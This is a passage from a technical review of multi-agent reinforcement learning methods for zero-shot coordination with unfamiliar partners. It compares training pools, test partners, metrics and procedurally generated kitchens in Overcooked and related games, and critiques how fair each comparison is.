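Yu and colleagues' comparison predates many of the current methods, and Knott and colleagues' tests predate FCP. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. In its method, a language model describes different styles of play and then writes a program for each one, and these programs form the training pool. The study compared this pool with others by testing the trained agents with four hand-written partners in each of four games, including a large open kitchen in Overcooked. The Overcooked scores below are means and standard errors over five runs.

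| Scripted partner | PopGen | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills pots | 36 ± 18 | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 17 ± 4 | 11 ± 0 |
| Fills pots and starts them | 341 ± 66 | 242 ± 117 | 150 ± 93 | 113 ± 70 | 81 ± 44 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 2 | 141 ± 18 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 2 | 112 ± 20 |

CoMeDi, which looks for incompatible conventions, scored clearly higher than FCP and MEP when paired with the two partners that only serve. With the partner that fills and starts pots, it had the lowest mean, but the runs varied too much to rank the methods. MEP was not clearly better than FCP with any of the four partners. PopGen had the highest average, 121 compared with 86 for CoMeDi, but the spread across runs was larger than that difference.

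Teiletche and colleagues attribute the zero scores to a lack of variety, because the self-play partners mostly put onions in pots and the agents trained with them never learned to do that job. But those partners also delivered practically no soup when paired with copies of themselves. They had not learned to finish the task, which is a more basic problem than sharing a convention. The final FCP and MEP agents also trained for only 4 million timesteps, compared with 100 million in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The scores therefore partly reflect how well an agent can learn to cook from each pool with little training.

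CoMeDi's advantage over FCP didn't extend to every game either. CoMeDi scored clearly lower than FCP in a food-gathering game (0.59 to 0.80) and a prey-hunting game (1.02 to 1.27).

### What a script can stand in for

Yu and colleagues used at most three scripts in any kitchen, so an average over them depends heavily on which ones they wrote. Language models make it much faster to write more. Teiletche and colleagues' system wrote a partner in about eight seconds on average, while training one by reinforcement learning took 48 minutes. Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write policies in isolation and told them to prepare for independently written partners. Such programs still need checking, since Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked partners matched their descriptions in only 63% of test games. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026)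 automates unit tests with a genetic algorithm, which varies conditions such as the agents' starting positions to find those where a team does worst.

A bigger worry is that the people who design a training method also write the scripts that test it. Yu and colleagues designed the tomato kitchens, the tomato scripts, and a pool that leaned towards tomatoes. They checked that the scripts were not copies of pool members by counting events in games with the HSP agent. On Distant Tomato, the average distance from a script to its nearest neighbour was 1.90, compared with 0.70 for a pool member. But a script that only pots tomatoes could be far from the pool on this measure just because it is more extreme. The result shows that HSP can prepare an agent for a kind of preference its designers thought of, but not that it can prepare one for any preference. PopGen has a similar advantage, because its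 agents are trained and tested with partners that are hand-written or machine-written programs. One of the styles the PopGen paper mentions, an "onion-to-pot master", sounds very much like the test partner who only fills pots.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem. It presents a benchmark rather than a competing method, and uses learned partners for training and four families of hand-written partners for testing. The tested agents, which try to adapt by reading the history of play, often scored below a random baseline. These scores measure how well those agents performed, but they don't rank the diversity methods, which were used only to supply training partners.

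Scripted partners may also behave unlike real people. A person is unlikely to scatter dishes for a whole game, and most people would change their plan if the agent kept spoiling their soup. When people played for the highest score on Distant Tomato, HSP did no better than FCP, so HSP's lead with the tomato script is a poor guide to how much it helps people on average.

A script can still expose a real failure if someone could have played well with it. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a competent partner as one that reaches some minimum score with its best response. The tomato script meets this standard easily, because HSP scored 278 with it and its best response must score at least that much. FCP's 16 is therefore at most 6% of the possible score. A competent partner can also have clear limits. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*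 (2026), a planner controls partners who lack certain abilities, such as picking up vegetables, so they still act sensibly within those limits.

Knott and colleagues would also dispute that a test partner has to be typical. Their early trials with people were too noisy to reveal much without a huge number of players. A small trial may also never include someone who walks away from the keyboard mid-game, though among enough users somebody will. Scripts and unit tests can show what an agent does when its partner walks away, but estimating how often that happens requires data from people.

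## Partners trained to have hidden preferences

A researcher can specify only a partner's preference, such as a dislike of delivering soup, and let reinforcement learning find the behaviour that follows from it, instead of scripting the whole behaviour. HSP fills half of its training pool this way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to build a test in *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners*, an early version of the ZSC-Eval paper.

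They also had evidence against the easiest alternative, testing an agent with partners from fresh training runs. They trained several MEP populations with different random seeds, settings and network architectures, and found that the populations were much alike in how often their members did various things in the kitchen.

### How ZSC-Eval makes its partners

A preference is a set of weights on game events, added to the game's own reward:

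$$r_w(s,a) = c\,r(s,a) + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

The sum has the same form as HSP's private reward, with a weight $w_j$ on each event $\phi_j$. The factor $c$ on the game's reward $r$ is either 1 or 0.1, so every partner has at least some interest in serving soup. Wang and colleagues build the test set for a kitchen as follows:

1. They draw the weights at random from a short list for each event. No weight is larger than 20 in either direction, and at most three are non-zero, which rules out the strangest mixtures.
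2. They train two agents together. One maximises the private reward $r_w$ and becomes the biased partner. The other maximises the ordinary game reward and becomes that partner's approximate best response.
3. They drop any partner that cannot deliver a single soup even with its best response.
4. From the remaining candidates, they choose a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible.
5. For each chosen partner, they add an earlier snapshot from its training that scores about half as much with a best response of its own. These snapshots supply less skilled partners.

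Suppose a partner has a weight of −20 for delivering soup and values the game's reward in full. It gains nothing overall from serving a soup itself, because the penalty cancels the reward of 20, but it keeps the 20 if the other cook serves. Training should therefore produce a partner that helps with the cooking and leaves the serving to the other cook, without anyone having to write rules for where it should stand or what it should do when the pots are full.

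Wang and colleagues trained up to 194 candidate partners per kitchen. The final sets had 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two. They trained each method five times and ran 50 episodes with every partner. People still have to choose the events and weights, as the researchers acknowledge, but this takes much less work than writing policies by hand.

### Choosing partners by the response they call for

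The selection step uses the partners' best responses rather than the partners themselves. Suppose one partner avoids fetching dishes and another avoids delivering soup. They behave differently, but the best teammate for both is one that fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and serves the soup. An agent that can do only this job will do well with both partners, so a test set that includes both counts one skill twice.

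Wang and colleagues describe an ideal test set as "diversity-complete". For every partner that can reach a minimum score with its best response, the set would contain a partner with the same best response. The minimum score excludes saboteurs. Nobody can list all the possible partners in a kitchen, so the researchers approximate the ideal with a measure they call best-response diversity.

For each partner $i$, they count how often its best response triggers each event and put the counts in a vector $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, and the diversity of the whole set is the determinant of the matrix of similarities:

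$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K)$$

With two partners this is easy to work out by hand. If both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is $s$, then

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

Let the first entry of each vector stand for potting onions and the second for serving soup. If two best responses only pot onions, both vectors are (1, 0), so $s = 1$ and the diversity is 0. If the second best response does some of each, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), then $s = 0.6$ and the diversity is 0.64. If it only serves soup, its vector is (0, 1), so $s = 0$ and the diversity is 1. The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span.

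There are far too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sample them using a determinantal point process, which picks each subset with a probability proportional to its determinant. They run it repeatedly and keep the subset with the highest determinant.

To test this approach, they trained 176 candidates for Coordination Ring and compared subsets chosen by best-response diversity with subsets chosen by the diversity of the partners themselves. Choosing by best-response diversity produced more varied best responses, but this is weak evidence because the method selects for that. The partners it chose also acted in more varied ways, which is more informative. In Coordination Ring, for instance, they used the counters more.

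The measure can misjudge diversity in three ways. The published formula uses raw counts rather than vectors of length 1, so a best response can raise the measured diversity just by causing more events. Any set with more partners than kinds of event has a determinant of 0, however varied the set is. Event counts also leave out routes, so the measure treats a best response that circles Coordination Ring clockwise as identical to one that circles anticlockwise if their counts match. The chosen set may still include both directions by chance, because the candidates come from separate training runs, but the selection does not favour sets that do. The test is therefore better at finding agents that cannot cope with a partner's preferences than agents that cannot cope with an unfamiliar convention.

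### Scoring against the best response

An average of raw scores gives most weight to the partners with whom high scores are possible. Best-response proximity (BR-Prox) corrects for this by averaging ratios instead:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \operatorname*{Aggr}_{i}\;\frac{J(\pi, \pi_i)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)}$$

$J$ is the expected score of a pair, $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th test partner, $\widehat{BR}$ is the approximate best response, and Aggr is some way of averaging over partners.

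The correction can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, the best possible scores with two partners are 200 and 60.

| | Score with partner 1 | Score with partner 2 | Mean score | Mean proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 180 (0.90 of best) | 15 (0.25 of best) | 97.5 | 0.575 |
| Agent B | 140 (0.70 of best) | 45 (0.75 of best) | 92.5 | 0.725 |

Agent A has the higher mean score because it is excellent with the more productive partner, while Agent B has the higher proximity because it gets a reasonable share of the possible score with both. B's result seems better for a test of how well an agent copes with unfamiliar partners.

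If the best response to a partner is poorly trained, the denominator will be too low, so every agent's proximity with that partner will be too high and could even exceed 1. This wouldn't change which agent does better with that partner, but it would change how much the partner counts in the average.

Wang and colleagues summarize results across partners with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme values, but it can also hide failures with up to a quarter of the test partners. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five has a plain mean of 0.6 but an interquartile mean of 0.8, the same as an agent that scores 0.8 with every partner. The researchers recommend also reporting the range of the middle half, but in this example that range doesn't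 reveal the failures either.

### Which methods came out ahead

The benchmark includes four of the standard layouts and several new kitchens, some with more than one recipe. Wang and colleagues ranked the methods by BR-Prox in what appear to be 27 settings, with three pool sizes for each of nine kitchens. The average ranks below are calculated from the full distribution of ranks they published.

| Method | First | In the top three | Last | Average place |
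|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 48% | 81% | 0% | 2.0 |
| MEP | 30% | 78% | 0% | 2.4 |
| FCP | 4% | 56% | 4% | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 7% | 37% | 11% | 3.9 |
| COLE | 7% | 26% | 4% | 4.6 |
| E3T | 4% | 19% | 0% | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0% | 4% | 81% | 6.5 |

The most useful comparison for the diversity claim is between FCP, which has no diversity objective, and MEP and TrajeDi, which do. All three trained with pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners and had the same number of training steps at each pool size. On average, TrajeDi ranked no better than FCP, while MEP ranked about one and a half places higher than FCP.

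MEP's extra practice with difficult partners probably doesn't explain this lead. Yu and colleagues tested MEP with and without the extra practice, using human proxies as partners, and the practice helped little. On Counter Circuit, MEP averaged 97 with it and 110 without it. On Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, it raised the average by only a few points. If the same holds for biased partners, MEP's lead over FCP is decent evidence that its diversity objective helps.

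It is harder to tell how much it helps, because ranks don't show the size of a difference. Kitchens where the methods perform almost equally, such as Forced Coordination, count as much as those where performance differs widely. Wang and colleagues built a new kitchen, Bothway Coordination, partly to fix this. It resembles Forced Coordination, but both cooks can reach the onions and the pots, which gives them more ways to share the work. In the early version of the benchmark, Bothway Coordination still could not separate the stronger methods.

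The 27 settings are also not independent. A method that does well in a kitchen with one pool size will probably do well there with the other two. Self-play and E3T don't use a pool, so each one's result in a kitchen presumably counts three times.

The clearest result in the table is that self-play came last, but the comparison was uneven. Wang and colleagues trained self-play agents for 10 million steps and the final FCP, MEP and TrajeDi agents for between 50 and 100 million. The benchmark also doesn't include self-play with varied restarts, so it can't show how much of the pool methods' lead comes from seeing more states.

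The comparison also used simplified versions of several methods. E3T lacked the part that predicts what its partner will do, and COLE ranked its earlier agents by reward instead of using its original, slower calculation. Their low rankings are therefore weaker evidence against the original methods.

### Stronger partners are harder

In the early version of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues split the test partners into two halves by how well each scored with copies of itself. They called the upper half experts and the lower half moderate. All the methods had lower proximity and more varied results with the experts.

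The researchers think this happens because the methods produce too few training partners that are both skilled and different from each other. The pools contain plenty of weak partners, since untrained and half-trained snapshots are easy to collect, so the agents get more practice at compensating for a poor cook than at fitting in with a good one. This explanation is plausible, but a weak partner may simply be easier to work with. If the partner does little, the agent's best plan is often to do most of the work alone, which even an agent trained by self-play may know how to do. With a skilled partner, more plans can succeed, but there are also more ways for the two to get in each other's way.

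The split doesn't measure skill very well either. A partner that cooks expertly but avoids serving soup will score badly with a copy of itself, since both avoid serving. It could count as moderate even though it would be an excellent teammate for someone who likes serving.

### The same test in football

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to Google Research Football, a football simulator in which agents control individual players. In their scenario, three attackers start at the edge of the penalty box and try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. The attackers can pass, dribble or move into space.

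The preferences here are simpler. Passing, catching and shooting can each have a weight of −5, 0 or 1, and scoring a goal has a weight of 1 or 5. At most three weights can be non-zero, and the goal weight always is, so a partner can have at most two other preferences. That allows 19 combinations of the other weights, and the two possible goal weights double this to the 38 preferences listed in Wang and colleagues' published code. Two of the 38 give weight only to goals, so they are not really preferences.

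Each method was trained three times and played with six test partners in 168 combinations. Self-play reached a BR-Prox of 0.20, while the five methods with partner pools scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping confidence intervals. Self-play averaged 0.09 goals per episode, and the pool methods averaged between 0.36 and 0.40. The pool methods clearly did better than self-play, but the test doesn't distinguish them from each other. FCP did about as well as the methods that deliberately vary their pools, so there is no sign here that a diversity objective helps.

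E3T's results suggest that a pool of partners is less valuable than it seemed. E3T scored 0.66 when its training partner was an even blend of its own policy and a random one. When Wang and colleagues reduced the random policy's share to 5%, it still scored 0.60. Occasional random moves by the training partner therefore closed most of the gap between self-play and the pool methods. A random training partner was also enough in the Button Game.

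The football test may also be too small to show finer differences. Six partners cannot cover many styles of play, and three training runs leave wide intervals. The largest difference between any two pool methods, 0.04 goals per episode, is smaller than the width of each method's interval. With more runs, that difference might become clear or disappear.

### HSP trained on partners much like these

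HSP came first more often than any other method in Overcooked, but half of its training pool consists of partners made in nearly the same way as the test partners. The weights that Yu and colleagues used to train HSP on the standard layouts look very similar to the weights of the ZSC-Eval test:

| Event | HSP training partners | ZSC-Eval test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching an onion | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
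| Fetching a dish | 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Putting an ingredient in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Standing still | not used | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| The game's own reward | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1 |

The two groups of partners have preferences about the same five events. The test partners also have a small preference about standing still, and their dislikes can be stronger.

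In the benchmark, HSP may even have trained with some of the agents it was later tested with. Wang and colleagues' instructions for running their code include a step that trains biased partners for the test, but no separate step that trains them for HSP. HSP's instructions begin with assembling a pool from existing agents, which suggests that both sets of partners come from the same candidates. The code may filter out the test partners before HSP trains, but there is no mention of this in the instructions.

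Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HSP builds its pool in a similar way but point to two differences. They select test partners by the diversity of their best responses, whereas HSP selects training partners by how much the partners themselves differ. They also restrict the range of rewards so that the test partners behave reasonably.

Neither difference weakens the objection much. The selection rule changes which candidates are tested but not the family they come from, and both rules favour extreme candidates, so they may often pick similar ones. The restriction mostly makes the test family narrower than the training family. HSP's partners could have preferences about all five events at once and no interest in the game's reward, while a test partner has at most three non-zero weights and always gains something from soup. An agent trained on the wider family should already have met partners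 similar to most of the test partners, except those with the stronger dislikes.

Wang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for generating training and test partners by the same method, because it makes the results less reliable. By that standard, HSP's first places are the least reliable part of their own ranking. The order of the other methods is more reliable, because none of them trains on partners with private preferences. MEP clearly leads this group.

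HSP's lead may still be real. Its average rank is only slightly better than MEP's, which is unsurprising given that MEP agents make up the other half of HSP's pool. HSP also did well with Yu and colleagues' scripted partners, which were not trained with any reward. Wang and colleagues report that their benchmark's results agree with those of a trial they ran with people. But the benchmark can't show how much of the lead comes from a general ability to adapt and how much from having trained with this kind of partner.

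A fair control would train the test partners separately, so that no agent appears in both training and testing, and would keep some kinds of preference out of HSP's training. For example, HSP could train with partners who have preferences about onions and dishes, and then meet partners who have preferences about picking up and delivering soup. A second experiment would swap the two groups, in case one kind of preference is easier to handle. If HSP still beat MEP with partners whose preferences were missing from its training, familiarity would be a poor explanation for its lead.

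The control should also measure how unfamiliar the test partners are, as Yu and colleagues did for their scripts by counting events. On Coordination Ring, the average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.72 for a script and 0.59 for a partner in HSP's pool. On Counter Circuit, the distances were 0.73 and 0.56. These gaps are much smaller than the one on Distant Tomato, so even hand-written partners were not very far from the pool in the onion kitchens. Repeating this measurement for every method's pool would show whether HSP's advantage shrinks as the test partners become less familiar.

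A different control would test whether HSP benefits from choosing varied partners or just from having biased ones. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test by keeping all 36 of their biased partners instead of the 18 that differed most. The full training pool grew from 36 to 54 partners, but scores with human proxies fell on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. This seems to favour choosing for variety, but the drop could also be due to the share of biased partners, which rose from a half to two-thirds. A cleaner comparison would fill the same 18 places with randomly chosen biased partners. Only HSP would need retraining for any of these controls, because the other methods' pools contain no biased partners.

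## Procedurally generated kitchens

Scripted and preference-biased partners behave in unfamiliar ways, but the agent meets them in a kitchen where it has trained for millions of steps. A person starting a new job has to get used to the kitchen and the colleagues at the same time. Several teams have written programs that generate kitchens, to train an agent in many layouts and test it in ones it has never seen.

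Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), the self-play method of Jha and colleagues, gets all its variety from such a program.

### Three kitchen generators

The program behind CEC builds each kitchen from one of the standard layouts:

1. It picks one of the five layouts at random and removes everything except the walls and the floor.
2. It puts an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a serving tile at random places on the walls that a cook can reach.
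3. It adds a second one of each on walls that are still empty.
4. It places the two cooks at random. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where a divider splits the kitchen, it puts one cook on each side.
5. It rotates half of the kitchens by a quarter turn and fills the space around each one with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.
6. It starts again if the stations are in the same places as in a held-out kitchen.

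The program can produce about $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion timesteps, or roughly ten million episodes, so an agent practically never sees the same kitchen twice. But almost all of this variety is in where the stations are, because there are only five wall plans, or ten counting rotations. The agent constantly trains inside the walls of the standard layouts, though never with their exact arrangement of stations.

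Scattering the stations can also change how much the cooks need to cooperate. In Forced Coordination, if two of every station are spread over the walls, one cook may have everything it needs on its own side and no longer depend on the other.

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) objects that CEC trains on variations of the kitchens it is tested in. The paper's own generator ignores the standard layouts. It places one to 15 walls anywhere on the grid, then the cooks and one or two of each station. It doesn't check whether the cooks can make soup, and in roughly a quarter of the random kitchens they can't. The training method has to find the useful kitchens.

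None of the methods tested did this well. The best one, in which a second network learns to design kitchens for the agent, averaged 13 points on the five standard layouts, less than one soup per game. An agent with the same architecture that trained directly on those layouts averaged 217. Each agent played with a copy of itself, so the low score shows that the agents had not learned to cook in kitchens like these, rather than that they struggled with unfamiliar partners.

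*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed set of 6,000 small kitchens and a path-finding algorithm to check that a cook could reach every station. Its training method chose kitchens and partners together. The method periodically froze a copy of the agent and added it to a pool of up to eight partners. For each partner, it kept a list of up to 1,000 kitchens in which the pair had scored worst. The agent then trained with whichever partner had the lowest score on its list, mostly in that partner's worst kitchens. This procedure depends on the reachability check, because an impossible kitchen would always score zero and never leave the list.

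On five held-out kitchens, with a human proxy as the partner, choosing partners this way worked better than picking them from the pool at random. Both versions built their pools the same way, so the improvement seems to come from the practice schedule rather than from more varied partners. You et al. think a pool of earlier versions of the agent offers too few different strategies. They compared their method only with other ways of choosing kitchens, so their results don't show how it compares with FCP or MEP.

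### The Dual Destination game

Jha and colleagues first tried their idea in a much simpler game. Two players start on opposite sides of a small grid with two goal squares, each the same distance from both players. The players lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points for each step they spend on different goals. If both head for the same goal, they earn nothing.

Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with partners who learned the opposite one. A player who responds perfectly to either convention loses 1 point on each of the first three steps and then gains 2 on each of the remaining 97. The total is 191 points out of a nominal 200, or 0.955.

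FCP's pool contains both conventions, so its agent can learn to take whichever goal the partner leaves free. The agent did better than self-play in the original game but failed when the goals moved. The CEC agents trained with random starting points and goals, which never included the original arrangement. With partners from other training runs, they scored 0.93 in that arrangement and 0.97 over 100 other new ones.

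A likely reason self-play works here with partners the agents didn't train with is that in most random arrangements, one player is closer to one of the goals, so every run can discover a sensible division of work. The agents also practice from many positions, which should help them react when a partner does something unexpected.

The advantage shrank when the game had more good solutions. In a second version, the players could use either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones. In the fixed arrangement, CEC scored 0.40 with new partners, compared with 0.25 for the pool method and 0.08 for self-play. CEC's score had fallen by more than half, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. The drop seems to be a sign that varied environments remove some conventions and leave others in place.

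### Results in the held-out kitchens

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T, using six training runs per method. CEC trained one agent on generated kitchens, while the other three methods trained a separate agent for each standard layout. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps.

CEC averaged 131 in cross-play on the standard layouts, higher than any method trained in those kitchens. CEC again scored highest on 100 held-out kitchens from the generator, while FCP and E3T scored zero in every one.

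A little specialised training made the CEC agent somewhat less general. Copies trained for another 100 million steps on a single standard layout did better on that layout, but they averaged only 42 on the 100 generated kitchens, well below the original agent.

CEC's lead on the standard layouts may not be reliable, because FCP averaged higher in Kang and colleagues' cross-play scores. The two teams trained their agents differently, and nobody has worked out which difference reversed the ranking.

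To check that the six CEC runs had not simply learned the same conventions, Jha and colleagues paired the agents of each method with the agents of every other method. They then treated the resulting table of scores as a game in which players choose a training method and gradually switch to methods that score above average. If $x_i$ is the share of players using method $i$ and $M$ is the table of scores, the shares change according to

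$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Mx)_i - x^{\top}Mx\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the average score of method $i$ against the current mix of players, and the second is the average score of all players. On both sets of kitchens, players moved towards CEC or its specialised version.

This calculation doesn't fully rule out shared conventions as the reason a method wins. Suppose two agents of method A score 130 together because they both circle clockwise, two agents of method B score 60, and a mixed pair scores 40. Method A does better than B once 18% of players use it, and then takes over, even though a B agent scores higher with another B agent than with an A agent. On the 100 generated kitchens the outcome was clear, because agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with each other.

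The individual pairings are more useful, and Jha and colleagues conclude from them that CEC worked with other methods' agents about as well as pool methods did. In Counter Circuit, for example, one self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise. The two struggled together, but a CEC agent could work with either. This is good evidence that CEC learned to adapt, though matching the pool methods is a more modest result than its lead in cross-play.

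### What the zeros mean

An agent that trains in one kitchen can learn where to walk without learning what the stations are for. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learns something like "go to the third square from the left and interact", which no longer makes soup if the pot is somewhere else. In cross-play in an unfamiliar kitchen, both agents have this problem, so they score zero even if they would have worked together perfectly in a kitchen they knew.

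This is a floor effect, where the task is so hard that a whole group of methods gets the lowest possible score and any differences between them disappear. The 100 kitchens very clearly distinguish training in many kitchens from training in one, but they cannot be used to compare FCP with E3T, or one diversity objective with another.

The usual remedies, more training runs and best-response proximity, don't help when every score is zero. More runs would reduce noise, but these scores have none, and best-response proximity divides each score by the best response's score, which still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues later tested more methods, including MEP and CoMeDi, which have diversity objectives, and PACE, which rewards the agent for identifying its partner. They trained each of these on one standard layout at a time, and all of them failed on 100 generated kitchens, as self-play and FCP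 did.

The zeros also poorly predict teamwork in a familiar kitchen. E3T scored zero on all 100 generated layouts, but it scored higher than CEC when people played with each agent on two of the standard layouts.

CEC can also score close to zero. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained it and tested it on 32 kitchens of their own, including mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple square room. It averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games, while agents trained on the researchers' random kitchens averaged 13. The unfamiliar walls are a plausible explanation, since CEC had trained with only five wall plans. But the researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it doesn't isolate the cause.

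### Different partners, equally varied kitchens

We can learn about partners from generated kitchens only by comparing methods that all train in many kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, using a five-by-five grid and holding out three of the standard layouts for testing.

Instead of coming from a pool, each partner mixes the agent's current policy with a random policy, as in E3T, but the random share can be anything from 0 to 100%. Some partners also have a lasting bias towards certain actions, such as moving left. The full method plays several games with each combination of kitchen and partner and selects the combinations whose scores vary most relative to their average. The agent probably has little to learn from a combination where it always fails or always succeeds.

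The test partners included scripted cooks, planners, agents trained to be incompatible with each other, and partners that moved at random or stood still. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations.

| Training partner | Choice of training kitchens | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent (CEC) | Random | 41 ± 9 | 20 ± 7 | 13 ± 4 |
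| Mixed partners, chosen at random | Random | 86 ± 7 | 54 ± 8 | 10 ± 2 |
| E3T partner, always half random | Selected | 82 ± 8 | 41 ± 10 | 7 ± 3 |
| Mixed partners, selected | Selected with the partner | 97 ± 7 | 60 ± 6 | 17 ± 4 |

The first two rows are the most useful for testing the diversity claim. Both methods trained in random kitchens, but the one that also trained with varied partners scored more than twice as high in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination, every method averaged less than one soup per game, so the scores there are too low to show much.

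These results show that held-out kitchens can reveal differences between methods of choosing training partners. They also suggest that varied partners are still needed when the kitchens vary. However, some of the test partners were very similar to the training partners. For example, practising with a partner who moves almost entirely at random prepares an agent well for a test partner who moves entirely at random. A separate score for the competent test partners would show whether the agent had also become better at working with them.

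### A pool trained across kitchens

Zhang and colleagues combined generated kitchens with a partner pool in a method called cross-environment co-play (CECP). In the first stage, they train several CEC agents from different random seeds and save an early, a middle and a late snapshot of each. Six agents go into the pool, which gives 18 partners, and two more are kept for testing. In the second stage, they train a new agent with the frozen partners, again in generated kitchens.

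This is essentially FCP with a different kitchen in each episode, so it has no diversity objective either. By one measure, the pool was about as varied as FCP's.

The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen. A recurrent network summarises the game so far in a vector $z_t$, and a second network uses this vector and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$. Training penalises poor predictions through the loss

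$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

To predict the next state well, the agent has to track its partner's behaviour, because that state depends partly on what the partner does. For example, if the partner is holding an onion next to a pot, the agent has to predict whether the onion is about to go in.

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a foraging game. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and are rewarded only when both stay on the same goal. The researchers tested four methods with familiar and new partners, and with familiar and new goal positions.

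All four methods (self-play, FCP, CEC and CECP) did well when both the partner and the positions were familiar. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved, as they did in the Dual Destination game. CEC coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC got about half of CECP's score.

The result for CEC shows that conventions can persist when the environment changes. For example, two agents could learn to meet at whichever goal is further left. That rule works wherever the goals are, so the agents have no reason to abandon it when the goals move. But it fails with a partner who prefers the goal on the right. A pool that contains both kinds of agent would force the new agent to watch which goal its partner is heading for.

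CECP also had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts, none of which it had trained on. On the 100 generated kitchens, it beat CEC, the only other method that didn't fail. It did best with human proxies on the standard layouts, and with people on the two Zhang and colleagues used in their trial.

CECP's lead over CEC in cross-play may be partly due to shared training partners. Zhang and colleagues describe a single set of six partners, so their CECP agents all seem to have trained with the same ones. The agents could have learned similar habits as a result, which would help them work with each other more than with other strangers. The separate CEC runs had no partners in common. The results with human proxies don't have this problem.

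CECP also takes seven times as much training as CEC. A CEC agent trains for 3 billion steps, while CECP trains six partners and a final agent for 3 billion steps each, or 21 billion in total. Jha and colleagues found that CEC was still improving when they stopped at 3 billion, so training it for longer might close part of the gap.

### How much the pool contributed

CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task. To find out how much each contributes, we would need four versions of the agent:

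| Training partner | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | CEC | Not reported |
| Pool of CEC agents | CECP without its prediction task | Full CECP |

Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions in the bottom row. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, so the task matters when the agent trains with a pool. They did not report how CEC performs with the prediction task. They also did not compare CECP without prediction to ordinary CEC, which would have shown what the pool adds by itself. All of CECP's lead over CEC could in principle come from prediction, or from combining prediction with the pool even if neither helps much alone.

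Some indirect evidence suggests that the pool helps. Zhang and colleagues could tell from CECP's internal vector whether its partner was an early, middle or late snapshot, and their guesses became more accurate as the game went on. They could not do this with CEC. CECP also played differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a well-trained partner, CECP usually put its onion in the closer, right-hand pot. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

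An agent that trains only with its current self never has to recognise a weaker partner in this way, so a pool with early snapshots could plausibly teach it to do so. But the CEC agent in this comparison also lacked a prediction task, which may be why the partner's skill was so easy to read from the vector of the agent that had one. The example also concerns skill rather than convention, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector captures a partner's general level better than its specific intentions.

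An earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety had failed. Jha and colleagues trained E3T agents in generated kitchens, with a partner whose policy was half random. On the standard layouts, these agents averaged 28 in cross-play, compared with 131 for CEC. On the 100 generated kitchens they averaged 58, more than the specialised CEC agents. During training, they earned about half as much reward as CEC in the same time. Jha and colleagues think that combining random partners with changing kitchens made learning too noisy, and that the agents might need a larger network and more training.

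This failure led Zhang and colleagues to add the prediction task, but it isn't evidence that training with a pool of partners would fail without that task. A partner that moves at random half the time gets in the way and makes it harder to learn which actions lead to soup, whereas a well-trained partner from a pool does useful work, even if its conventions are unfamiliar.

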